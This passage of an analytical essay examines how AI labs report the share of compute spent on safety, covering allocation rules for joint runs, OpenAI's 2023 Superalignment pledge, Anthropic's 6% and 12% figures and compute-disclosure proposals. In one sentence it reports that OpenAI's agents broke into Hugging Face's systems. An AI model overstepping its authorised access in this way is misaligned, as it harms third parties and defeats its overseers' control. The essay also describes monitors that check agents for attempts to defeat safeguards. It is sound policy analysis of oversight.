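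When the total includes compute for serving customers, a lab's safety share also depends on how much of its compute goes to serving them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. If a lab's customer share fell from 44% to 27% while direct safety work stayed at 6.0% of the rest of its compute, its safety share of all compute would rise from 3.4% to 4.4%, and the lab could announce an increase of nearly a third.

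If a lab subtracted only the cost of serving paying customers from its total compute spending, it would count the cost of serving free users as research and development. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users accounted for up to $640 million of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

A safety share measured in money also depends on when spending is counted. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute whose cost it spread over several years. That makes $4 billion, while Epoch AI puts the company's research and development compute for the year at around $5 billion. A hypothetical safety budget of $300 million would be 7.5% of $4 billion and 6.0% of $5 billion.

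### Changing the week

The choice of sample week can also change the share by several points. Suppose the example lab's pretraining runs for 8 of the quarter's 13 weeks, and the pretraining chips serve customers for the other 5. All other development work continues at a constant rate.

Direct safety work then takes 60/13, or 4.6 units, every week. In a week with pretraining, the lab uses 37.5 units on that run and 53.8 on everything else, so the direct-only share is 4.6/91.3, or 5.1%. In a week without it, the share is 4.6/53.8, or 8.6%. The lab could report either figure for a sample week, although its share for the quarter is 6.0%.

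There is some evidence that labs move chips between uses like this. Gan quotes the registration statement Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. Customers should therefore quickly take up the chips freed when a training run ends. Anthropic also warns in the filing that hardware may prove poorly suited if its needs change, so the switch might be slower or less complete than the example assumes.

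Anthropic based its 6% figure on the sample week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). An outsider can't tell from the percentage whether a large run was occupying the chips that week.

Including customer use in the total would remove this problem for the example lab. Chips that leave pretraining would still be counted, so the weekly total would be constant and the share would be 3.0% every week. However, the share would then depend on how many customers the lab has.

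### Two labs that change places

People will want to use safety shares to compare labs. Suppose a second lab, Lab B, has the same total of 1,000 units. It uses 100 units for direct safety work, compared with 60 at the example lab, but only 300 for joint runs, compared with 560.

| Rule for joint runs | Example lab | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Ratio of direct work | 13.6% | 14.3% |
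| Equal halves | 34.0% | 25.0% |
| Any safety purpose | 62.0% | 40.0% |

Lab B is ahead in the first two rows and behind in the last two. To find where the order flips, give every joint run at both labs the same weight w and set the two safety counts equal:

**60 + 560w = 100 + 300w**

This gives w = 40/260, or 15.4%, where both labs have a safety share of 14.6%. A reader who thinks less than 15.4% of joint compute is really for safety would rank Lab B first, and one who thinks more of it is would rank the example lab first.

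The 15.4% figure is close to the middle of the thirteen keys. If each key counted the same fraction of joint compute at both labs, Lab B would be ahead under six keys and the example lab under seven. The key based on the ratio of direct work counts a slightly different fraction at each lab, but Lab B is still ahead under it.

The example lab deserves little credit for its lead at the higher weights, which comes from having more joint compute, more than half of it pretraining. But this doesn't show that Lab B is the safer developer, since the example lab may do more of its safety training inside joint runs.

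The comparison gets worse when each lab picks its own key. If the example lab split its joint runs in half and Lab B counted only direct work, they would publish safety shares of 34.0% and 10.0%. The example lab would appear more than three times as committed to safety, even though it does less direct safety work.

### Following one lab over time

A reader who distrusts the level of a safety share can still learn from simple changes in it, provided the lab keeps using the same key. If the example lab moves 40 units from capability research to alignment research, its share rises by 4.0 points under twelve of the thirteen keys. Under the ratio of direct work it rises by 9.1 points, from 60/440 to 100/440, because the lab also applies the new proportion to its joint runs.

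The same 4.0-point increase can look very different when reported as a relative change. Under the direct-only key, the lab's safety share rises from 6.0% to 10.0%, an increase of two-thirds. Under the any-safety-purpose key, it rises from 62.0% to 66.0%, an increase of about 6%.

Changing the key affects the reported share far more than a real change of this size does. If the lab switches from the tokens key to the Shapley value, its share rises by 16.8 points with no change in how it uses its compute. To get the same rise under the tokens key, it would have to move 168 units, almost half of its capability research, into safety research.

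Even if a lab keeps the same key, readers may get the direction of change wrong. Adding compute to a joint run raises the lab's safety share if the run's weight is above the current share and lowers it if the weight is below, just as a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it is above that average. Suppose the example lab doubles its pretraining, the cost estimates for pretraining also double, and everything else stays the same.

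| Effect of doubling pretraining | Keys |
|---|---|
| Share falls | Direct only, incremental cost, tokens processed, owning team, training examples, explicit safety objective |
| Share stays the same | Ratio of direct work |
| Share rises | Research staff, Shapley value, proportional to stand-alone costs, equal halves, stand-alone cost, any safety purpose |

Under the explicit-safety-objective key, for instance, the share falls from 32.0% to 24.6%, while under the Shapley value it rises from 26.9% to 30.0%. Two analysts who had each tracked the lab for years, each consistently using a different key, could disagree about whether it was becoming more or less focused on safety.

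### Choosing the key to suit the question

One could object that the gap isn't a defect, because different keys suit different questions and a sensible reader will pick the right one. The incremental cost, 9.8%, is the share of compute the lab would free by giving up safety. The stand-alone cost, 44.0%, is the share it would use if safety were its only purpose. Direct compute alone gives a figure that the lab can't raise by relabelling its joint runs.

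I think this is correct but incomplete. It means that 9.8% and 44.0% don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. It also gives people a better way to argue about keys than asking which one is fair. They can say what they want to find out and then check whether a key measures it.

The lab, not outsiders, applies the rule for splitting shared runs and publishes the resulting percentage. Suppose three labs each have 1,000 units of development compute and report a safety share of 34%, and a reader wants to know how much compute each would free by stopping its safety work.

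- The first is the example lab, which has split its joint runs in half. It would free 98 units.
- The second has counted only direct work, so it has 340 units of direct safety compute and would free at least that much.
- The third has no direct safety work at all. It has counted a 340-unit pretraining run as safety because its researchers study the resulting model. If safety text makes up 1% of that run, as at the example lab, it would free about 3 units.

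The reader has chosen the right question and knows which rule for splitting shared runs fits it, but can't work out the answer from the 34% figure without knowing which rule each lab used.

The same problem affects policy. Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research, and compares how much each source reduces the risk of catastrophe per unit of service customers lose. In the baseline model, if customers can immediately use all the chips that research no longer needs at the end of the development period, the extra compute should come from customers unless capability research takes more than 64% of the lab's compute, in which case it should come from capability research.

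Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that the extra compute should come from capability research. That 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, and Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below the threshold for that conclusion. The size of the safety part depends on the rule used to split shared runs. If we take 73% as exact and subtract 6% of it for safety, 69% of the compute spending is left and the extra compute should still come from capability research. If we subtract 26.9% of it, the example lab's share under the Shapley value, 53% is left and the extra compute should come from customers.

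## How do the percentages that labs have published fare under this test?

To interpret a published safety percentage, a reader must know what the lab counted as safety, how it split joint runs, what total it divided by, which period it measured and who checked the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published percentages about safety compute, but neither has answered all of these questions.

### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

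In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that amount. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI gave it far less in the compute budget, which the company revised every quarter, and routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

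These people spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. But the sources all described a shortfall and disagreed only about when the problems began. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, also wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". These accounts are good evidence that the team didn't get its 20%, though Kahn doesn't report how much it did get.

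It is harder to say how much compute would have kept the promise. One of Kahn's sources said there were never any clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first, with most of the commitment in the fourth year.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The table uses the 2023 figure as an assumption for the compute "secured to date". It shows how many chips each reading would reserve for safety, and what share of OpenAI's later totals they would make up.

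| Reading of the pledge | Chips reserved | Share of fleet, end of 2024 | Share of fleet, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year for four years | 20,600 | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% a year for four years | 5,150 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1,030 at first | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Even on the most generous reading of its pledge, OpenAI could have been keeping it in full at the end of 2025 with little more than 1% of its compute. The share falls because the pledge was a percentage of a fixed past amount of compute, and OpenAI's fleet of chips grew about 17-fold in two years. Using all the chips it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have supplied the full four years of pledged compute in about 17 days.

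The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates doesn't change the result much. The 1.2% becomes 1.6% at the low end of its range for 2025 and 0.9% at the high end. It becomes 2.4% if the total includes only research and training, which took roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year.

The share also depends on the unit. OpenAI has reported its capacity as electrical power, about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, which is 6.7% of the 2024 figure and 2.1% of the 2025 figure. The share falls more slowly in gigawatts because newer chips do more work with the same power.

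The largest uncertainty is what "secured" means. OpenAI rents nearly all of the hardware it uses, so secured compute may include capacity that it has under contract but can't use yet. The website Tech Jack Solutions reports that OpenAI passed 10 gigawatts of secured capacity a little over a year after January 2025. That is more than five times what the company was running at the end of 2025, so a fifth of it would exceed all the capacity in use at that time.

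The gap was probably smaller in July 2023. But if OpenAI then had contracts for as many additional chips as it was using, the pledge would double to 41,200 chips, or 10.7% of the fleet at the end of 2024. However, OpenAI was growing quickly and probably had fewer than 103,000 H100-equivalents in July, which would make the pledge smaller.

People also disagree about which work the 20% was for. Kahn's sources measured the compute of one team. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI described the 20% as a commitment to AI safety over several years, which could include the work of other teams. A company that attributes a large share of its joint runs to safety might reach 20% without giving its safety team any more chips. Kahn's report doesn't show whether OpenAI kept this broader promise.

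The broader reading is hard to justify, though, because OpenAI announced the 20% as part of a plan to control superintelligent AI, and a run that teaches today's chatbot to refuse harmful requests isn't obviously part of that plan.

The dispute became harder to resolve after the team had gone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing, and that it needed "harmony of safety and capabilities". Such work happens largely in shared runs, so the safety share depends more on the rule used to split them. The four years also don't end until July 2027, and on the reading that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year, most of it isn't overdue.

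### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's figures are easier to interpret because they describe compute it had already used. The company found that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, went to safety. For research and development led by AI, the share was about 12%.

The 6% is a share of research and development compute, which excludes chips that serve customers. The company's description of safety work, as given in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), includes "evaluation", which could mean only tests for dangerous capabilities or ordinary capability tests as well. At the example lab, the direct-only share is 6.0% under the narrower reading, but it would be 9.0% if the 30 units of ordinary capability tests counted too.

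Anthropic counted ties between safety and capability as capability, and Soni reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative for this reason. The rule resembles the direct-only key, but it applies only to ties. A natural extension would count each run entirely toward the purpose it advanced more.

Under that extended rule, the example lab's share would be 6.0%. Pretraining and post-training count as capability because they mainly serve it. Dual-purpose research serves both purposes equally, and ties go to capability. If the staff instead decided that the dual-purpose research was 51% safety, all 60 units would count as safety and the share would double to 12.0%. Anthropic's 6% could be similarly sensitive to small differences of opinion if many of its runs were close to an even split.

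The extended rule could also overstate the safety share of some runs, since it would count a run that was 60% safety as 100%. So Anthropic's 6% isn't a strict minimum, though it is probably near the bottom of the range that different keys would give. How far it is from the top depends on how much compute joint runs used. If they used 30% of research and development compute that week and Anthropic counted none of it as safety, the most generous key would give 36%.

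A single week may also not be typical, as the example lab's weekly figures showed. Anthropic calls its measurements a snapshot and expects the numbers to shift if labs coordinate to slow down.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* includes the company's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power.

### The 12% for work led by AI

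The 12% is a share of a smaller total than the 6%, because it covers only compute for AI-led research and development. Safety's share of that compute was twice its share of the whole, so AI-led work can have used at most about half of the whole.

Let a be the fraction of research and development compute that went to AI-led work, and r the safety share of all the other research and development compute. If the AI-led compute is part of the total behind the 6%, then:

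**6% = 12% × a + r × (1 − a)**

Solving for r gives:

**r = (6% − 12% × a) / (1 − a)**

If AI-led work took 25% of the compute, the safety share of the rest was 4%, and if it took 40%, that share was 2%. Since the share can't be negative, AI-led work can't have taken more than half of the compute, or slightly more allowing for rounding.

The 26% of research and development work that Claude "leads" is not a suitable value for *a*, because it measures work in August, while the safety shares measure compute in July. A task that takes an engineer a week may need almost no chips, and a pretraining run that people lead may need a great many.

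The 12% also doesn't show that AI agents lean towards safety research, because leaving the huge joint runs out of the total can raise the safety share by itself. Suppose that agents in the example lab lead half of its direct safety work and half of its direct capability work, but none of the joint runs. They then lead 30 units of safety work and 190 units of capability work, so the safety share of their compute is 30/220, or 13.6%. That is more than double the lab's overall 6.0%, although the agents split their direct work between safety and capability exactly as the rest of the lab does.

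Anthropic's 12% may have a similar explanation, or its staff may have given Claude more of the safety experiments. The two percentages are consistent with either explanation, so a reader would also need to know how much compute AI-led work used and whether that work included any large training runs.

### How the press read the two figures

The 12% figure confused several reporters. Soni, Business Today and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* describe it as the safety share of AI-led research compute. EconoTimes instead reports that AI-led work made up about 12% of all research and development compute. Ghaffary combines the two figures into a range, writing that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

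The table applies each reading to 1,000 units of research and development compute.

| Account | What the 12% measures | What follows for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Soni, Business Today, Globes | Safety's share of AI-led compute | 60 units for safety; AI-led total unknown |
| EconoTimes | AI-led work's share of all R&D compute | 60 units for safety; 120 units AI-led |
| Ghaffary | Upper end of a range for safety monitoring | 60 to 120 units for monitoring |

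EconoTimes reports the 6% correctly but wrongly presents the 12% as a measure of automation. A reader who relied on it would think they knew how much compute AI-led research used, when the correct figures show only that it was at most about half. They also wouldn't know how much of that research was about safety.

Ghaffary's version changes both the amount and the subject. Anthropic gave two percentages, each of a different total, but a range of 6 to 12% suggests that it was unsure of a single number. Monitoring, which means watching what AI systems do and stopping them when necessary, is also a different activity from alignment research. Anthropic reported on its monitoring in the same publication, which may explain the confusion. It said that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform, and it screened every action before an agent carried it out.

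Reporters attached the percentage to the wrong total even though the right one was clearly described, and the mistake did not depend on any dispute about joint runs. A lab that publishes a percentage without describing the total should expect worse mistakes.

### Who has checked Anthropic's figures

Anthropic measured its own compute. It plans to bring evaluators from several outside organizations into the company to monitor metrics such as these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The July figures predate this monitoring, which could make future figures more reliable.

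METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined a related question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looks at how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), it found that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. The safety share is a separate question, because a lab could double its speed with the share unchanged.

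The review also shows that the public can be left with little of the evidence behind an outside check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but thought it was the right decision. He also said the review was separate from the planned evaluators.

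A check of the safety share could run into the same problem. To confirm how a lab classified its joint runs, an evaluator has to look at each one, and the lab's competitors would like to see a list of its experiments.

### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

OpenAI published another 20% figure, unrelated to the pledge, in August 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored".

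Inference is the use of a model to produce output, whether for a customer or during training. In the new system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. The compute this takes varies substantially between workloads.

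If a lab uses 100 units of compute for monitored inference and monitoring adds 20, the overhead is 20%, but monitoring's share of the combined compute is 20/120, or 16.7%. The overhead is always larger than the share because the share's denominator includes the monitoring.

Even 16.7% is too high as a share of a whole training run, because in reinforcement learning the chips also adjust the model's parameters, which isn't inference. Suppose a run takes 60 units of compute for inference and 40 for adjusting parameters. Monitoring adds 20% of the 60, or 12 units, which is 12/112, or 10.7%, of the total.

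The share of the lab's total compute is smaller still. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, a more advanced model, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. It doesn't list pretraining among the uses that require monitoring. If 100 of the example lab's 1,000 units were monitored inference, monitoring would add 20 units and raise the direct-only share from 6.0% to 80/1,020, or 7.8%.

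Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, correctly says that OpenAI's monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* starts with the same base but then describes the overhead as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. That would be true only if monitoring added 25% to the work it covers and every other chip in the cluster were running monitored inference.

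In one respect, OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead is the most straightforward of the published figures, because monitoring is separate from the run being monitored and the lab doesn't have to split anything. The 20% is the extra compute that OpenAI would save on those runs if it stopped monitoring them.

Monitoring compute is an odd measure of commitment to safety because it grows with the capability work that makes monitoring necessary. Suppose the example lab adds another 100 units of monitored inference to train a more capable model. Monitoring rises from 20 to 40 units, and the direct-only share rises from 7.8% to 100/1,140, or 8.8%. A reader could take the higher percentage as a turn towards safety, although the lab has expanded its capability training. A strict accountant might prefer to treat monitoring as part of doing capability work responsibly and count it with the run.

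The 20% overhead also leaves out most of what OpenAI says it is doing. The company describes improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behavior and training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. Those changes take place inside joint runs.

It also doesn't cover delays. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to more secure systems. A pause can raise the safety share without any additional safety research. If the example lab stopped post-training for two weeks and left the chips idle, its direct-only share of the compute it used in those weeks would be 7.5% instead of 6.0%.

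### Four kinds of 20%

A lab may also announce that it has shifted compute to safety, but readers can't work out the new share without knowing the old one. A lab that moves 5% of its compute from capability to safety could be going from 1% to 6% or from 30% to 35%.

When a lab says it has shifted a percentage of its compute, it is also often unclear what the percentage refers to. If the example lab says that it has moved 20% to safety, it may mean 20% of all its development compute (200 units) or 20% of its capability research (70 units). On the direct-only key, moving 200 units would raise the safety share from 6.0% to 26.0%, while moving 70 would raise it to 13.0%. If the 200 units came from chips that had been serving customers, total development compute would also grow, to 1,200 units, and the safety share would be 260/1,200, or 21.7%.

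The next table shows how much compute the same percentage can represent at a lab the size of the one in the example. In the last row, the lab has grown 17-fold since its pledge, as OpenAI did between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

| Statement | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gets 20% of our compute | 20% of 1,000 | 200 for all safety work |
| We moved 20% of our compute to safety | 20% of 1,000 | 200 more than before |
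| Monitoring adds 20% to the work it covers | 20% of 100 | 20 for monitoring alone |
| Safety gets 20% of the compute we had at the time of the pledge | 20% of 59 | 12 for the pledged work |

OpenAI's 20% of August 2026 and Anthropic's 6% don't show which lab puts a larger share of its compute into safety, because they cover different work. OpenAI's figure excludes safety research, which is the main component of Anthropic's. Anthropic also monitors its agents, but Infobae doesn't list monitoring among its examples of safety work, so the 6% may or may not include the compute for it.

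To compare the two labs on the same basis, a reader would need to know OpenAI's total research and development compute, how much of it OpenAI monitors and how much it uses for safety research. The reader would also need to know where Anthropic counts its monitoring. Business Today reports that Anthropic sees the lack of standard methods as an obstacle to comparing labs.

### A different sort of number

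Late in 2026, the two labs published figures that avoid the problem of splitting shared runs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the same kind of record for Anthropic.

Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Nobody would have to decide how much of a run was for safety, because loss is a property of the pretrained model as a whole and the milestone concerns what the lab can do. A lab that made great progress with little compute would get full credit for it, unlike under a safety share.

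But loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Kaplan identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The milestones may also be as hard to agree on as the allocation keys. People who want to know how a lab divides its resources still need a safety share, since a loss curve doesn't show this.

The table sets out what is known and unknown about the percentages from OpenAI and Anthropic.

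| Question | OpenAI's 20% pledge, 2023 | Anthropic's 6% and 12%, July 2026 | OpenAI's 20% overhead, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as safety? | Known: work on controlling superintelligent AI. Disputed: other safety work | Known: work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Unclear: monitoring | Known: monitoring of certain models' activity |
| How were joint runs split? | Unknown | Known: ties count as capability. Unclear: runs that serve one purpose more | No split needed |
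| What was the total? | Known: compute "secured" by July 2023. Unknown: whether this includes contracts | Known: R&D compute for the 6%, its AI-led part for the 12%. Unclear: size of that part | Known: the monitored inference. Unknown: its size |
| Over what period? | Known: four years. Unknown: how much in each year | Known: one week. Unclear: whether it was typical | Known: an estimate as of August 2026. Unknown: the period behind it |
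| Who checked? | No known outside check; Kahn's sources say the team fell far short | No known outside check; evaluators planned | No known outside check |

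## What would a lab have to disclose for its percentage to be readable?

A lab could answer all five questions in about a page, printed next to the percentage. That page is a basis statement, a published account of the boundary, the key and the weights behind a safety share. The table shows a basis statement for the example lab, assuming that the lab has just switched from the tokens key to the Shapley value and that its runs were the same in the previous quarter. The audit is also invented.

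| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | 1 million H100-equivalent hours, with a conversion ratio for each type of chip |
| Boundary | Development compute, without the chips that serve customers |
| Period | One quarter of 2,190 hours |
| Total | 1,000 units |
| Direct safety compute | 60 units: 20 for dangerous-capability evaluation, 40 for alignment and interpretability research |
| Joint runs | Pretraining 300, post-training 200, dual-purpose research 60 |
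| Key | Shapley value |
| Weights, in the same order | 0.405, 0.275, 0.542 |
| Estimates behind the weights | Safety alone: 240, 90, 50. Capability alone: 297, 180, 45 |
| Safety share | 26.9% |
| Share under other keys | Direct only 6.0%, incremental cost 9.8%, any safety purpose 62.0% |
| Earlier figure, restated | Previous quarter: 10.1% as published, 26.9% under the new key |
| Checks | An outside auditor checked the chip-hours and the type of each run. Nobody checked the stand-alone estimates |

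The restated figure stops readers from taking the change of key for a near-tripling of the lab's safety work.

The conversion ratios can noticeably change a small share. Suppose the 40 units of alignment research took 100 million hours on an older chip that the lab rates at 0.4 of an H100. If the chip rates 0.5 on another measure of performance, the research comes to 50 units, and the direct-only share rises from 6.0% to 70/1,010, or 6.9%.

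A lab would need to list its joint runs alongside the period its percentage covers, because it can move a large run from one quarter to the next. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. If the example lab moved its pretraining into the next quarter and let customers use the chips, its direct-only share would be 60/700, or 8.6%, in the quarter without the run. If the next quarter then held two such runs, the share would be 60/1,300, or 4.6%. A reader who sees "pretraining 0" in one statement and "pretraining 600" in the next can work out that the timing of the runs changed the share.

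### Three numbers or five

A reader who disagrees with the lab's key can replace it, as long as the lab publishes its direct safety compute, the size of each joint run and the total. With a, b and c as the reader's own weights for pretraining, post-training and dual-purpose research, the share is:

**share = (60 + 300a + 200b + 60c) / 1,000**

A reader who counts 5% of pretraining, 30% of post-training and half of the dual-purpose research as safety gets (60 + 15 + 60 + 30) / 1,000, or 16.5%. Readers can try their own weights without the lab's permission, but to apply one of the measured keys exactly, they also need the measurement, such as the safety share of tokens.

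A lab that doesn't want to list its runs can publish three numbers instead of five: 60 units of direct safety compute, 560 of joint compute and 1,000 in total. Readers can use these to calculate the lower and upper limits of the safety share, 6.0% and 62.0%. They can also calculate the share if joint compute is split equally, 34.0%, or in proportion to direct work, 13.6%, since the direct capability compute must be 1,000 − 60 − 560 = 380 units. They can't calculate the share under the Shapley value or any other rule that treats pretraining differently from post-training.

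The three totals alone would distinguish the three labs that all reported a safety share of 34%. The first would disclose 60 units of direct safety compute, the second 340, and the third none.

### Rules that already exist for shared burdens

Environmental analysts have faced a similar problem for decades. A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, but many processes make several products at once. A dairy herd, for instance, yields both milk and beef, so an analyst calculating the emissions from a litre of milk has to decide how much of the herd's emissions to assign to the milk.

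The international standard ISO 14044 sets an order of preference for handling a process that serves several products. The analyst first tries to avoid splitting it, either by dividing the process into parts that each serve one product or by widening the study to cover the other products. If that fails, the analyst splits by a physical relationship, or failing that, by another relationship, such as economic value. Whenever several allocation procedures "seem applicable", the standard says that "a sensitivity analysis shall be conducted" to show how a different choice would change the result. This rule binds anyone who claims to have followed the standard, but it doesn't oblige a company to carry out an assessment.

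If the sawmill described earlier split its emissions by quantity and by sales value, as it did its costs, the analyst would have to report both shares for the lower-grade lumber, 25% and 20%.

For the example lab, the five keys that pass the cost test could reasonably count as procedures that "seem applicable", and a sensitivity analysis would give a range from 9.8% to 44.0%. The weakness is that "seem" leaves the choice of procedures to the analyst, and one who wants a narrow range can decide that only two similar procedures apply.

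American charities work under a stricter disclosure rule. ASC 958-720, the section of US accounting standards on non-profits' expenses, covers activities that combine fundraising with programme work or management. A charity may split the joint costs only if the activity passes tests of purpose, audience and content. If it fails any of them, the charity generally has to report all the costs as fundraising, even those that would otherwise count as programme work. Doubtful costs therefore go in the category the charity would like to keep small, much as the strict keys count doubtful compute as capability.

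In the notes to its accounts, a charity that splits its joint costs has to disclose the types of joint activity, the fact that it allocated the costs, and the total amount with "the portion allocated to each functional expense category". The standard encourages a breakdown by type of activity but doesn't require one.

The charity rule doesn't apply to AI companies, but a lab could write a short note in the same form. The example lab would write that it had allocated 560 units of joint compute, 209 to safety and 351 to capability. A reader who knew that the lab had counted 269 of its 1,000 units as safety could subtract the 209 to find that 60 were direct safety compute. The safety share would therefore be 6.0% if none of the joint compute counted as safety and 62.0% if all of it did. ISO 14044 requires an alternative method, which the charity rule doesn't, but it doesn't require the amounts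 in this form. A lab that followed both would have most of a basis statement.

### The AI Futures Project's proposal

The most detailed plan for publishing a lab's use of compute came out in November 2026. Lifland argued for what the AI Futures Project calls verified compute allocation disclosures, and a week later Dean and Larsen explained how they would work. The disclosures are meant to slow AI development in a way that competitors and the public can check, so the key number is the share of compute that goes to capability work.

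In the first step, the company logs every job that runs on its chips. An entry for a research job records its owner, the type of chip, the time window, the code and the datasets. It also records which other jobs or AI agents the job started, and which agent started it. When a model answers requests, the entry records the model and the number of tokens. If the requests come from outside customers, it also records whether the output is later used in training.

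The company then converts the hours into a common unit and classifies the jobs, partly with AI systems and partly by hand. It estimates idle compute separately, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. Every two weeks, say, it publishes the result with its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and an outline of its methods. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as non-capability research. A third-party auditor verifies the whole disclosure, which includes any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

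Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, then move to financial disclosures or direct regulation.

This is mostly a basis statement, with the unit, boundary, period, method and auditor. It also lists idle chips on a separate line, which is missing from many published percentages, including the example lab's.

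Dean and Larsen's invented sample has no line for joint runs. They count any work that advances capabilities as capabilities work, so each joint run goes entirely into that category. A reader can't tell whether the 64% of compute listed under capabilities research and development is nearly all capability work or consists largely of joint runs such as post-training. If it is largely joint runs, a different rule for splitting them could give a much higher safety share, but the sample doesn't include the figures needed to calculate it.

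The example lab would have the same problem. In this format, it would report 940 units of capabilities work and 60 units of everything else, which would hide the 560 joint units. One more line, dividing the 940 into 380 that serve only capability and 560 that serve both purposes, would restore the upper limit. The lab could produce this line from the proposed log, which points to the code and datasets of every research job, but someone would still have to label the jobs.

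For the same reason, the sampling covers only compute labelled non-capability. If a tenth of that compute were really capability work, 30 projects drawn in proportion to compute would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing all of it. That makes the sample a decent test of whether the safety category contains capability work, but the disclosure includes no similar test of how much safety work is in the capabilities category.

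Even the capability figure depends on whether it includes certain customer traffic. In the sample, 2% of compute goes to serving customers whose requests later feed into training. Dean and Larsen leave this out of the 64% for research and development but include it when they say capabilities take 66% of compute.

### An error of 6% and a share of 6%

Dean and Larsen also claim, in a one-line summary, that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to get around the rules. They don't say what the 6% is a percentage of. This matters because the example lab's direct-only safety share is also 6%, so an error of 6% of total compute would be as large as the share itself.

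| If the 6% error is a percentage of | Error at the example lab | The 6.0% share could really be |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 units | 60 units | 0% to 12.0% |
| The 940 units counted as capability | 56.4 units | 0.4% to 11.6% |
| The 60 units counted as safety | 3.6 units | 5.6% to 6.4% |

The first two readings seem more natural for a proposal about limiting capability work, and under either one, an audited safety share of 6% would be almost uninformative. A company under a capability cap also has a reason to label capability work as something else, so its true safety share would more likely be below the reported one than above it.

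A 6% error rate is still acceptable for its intended use. If capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute and the limit is 15%, an auditor who is off by six percentage points will still notice that the company is over the limit. But the same auditor couldn't confirm that the company had raised its safety research from 4% to 8% of compute.

### When the percentage becomes a limit

A vague safety percentage misleads readers of a press release, and if a regulation uses the same percentage, it determines how many chips a company has to move to safety work.

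Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems that improve their successors. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan cites a different option from the AI Futures Project, which would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

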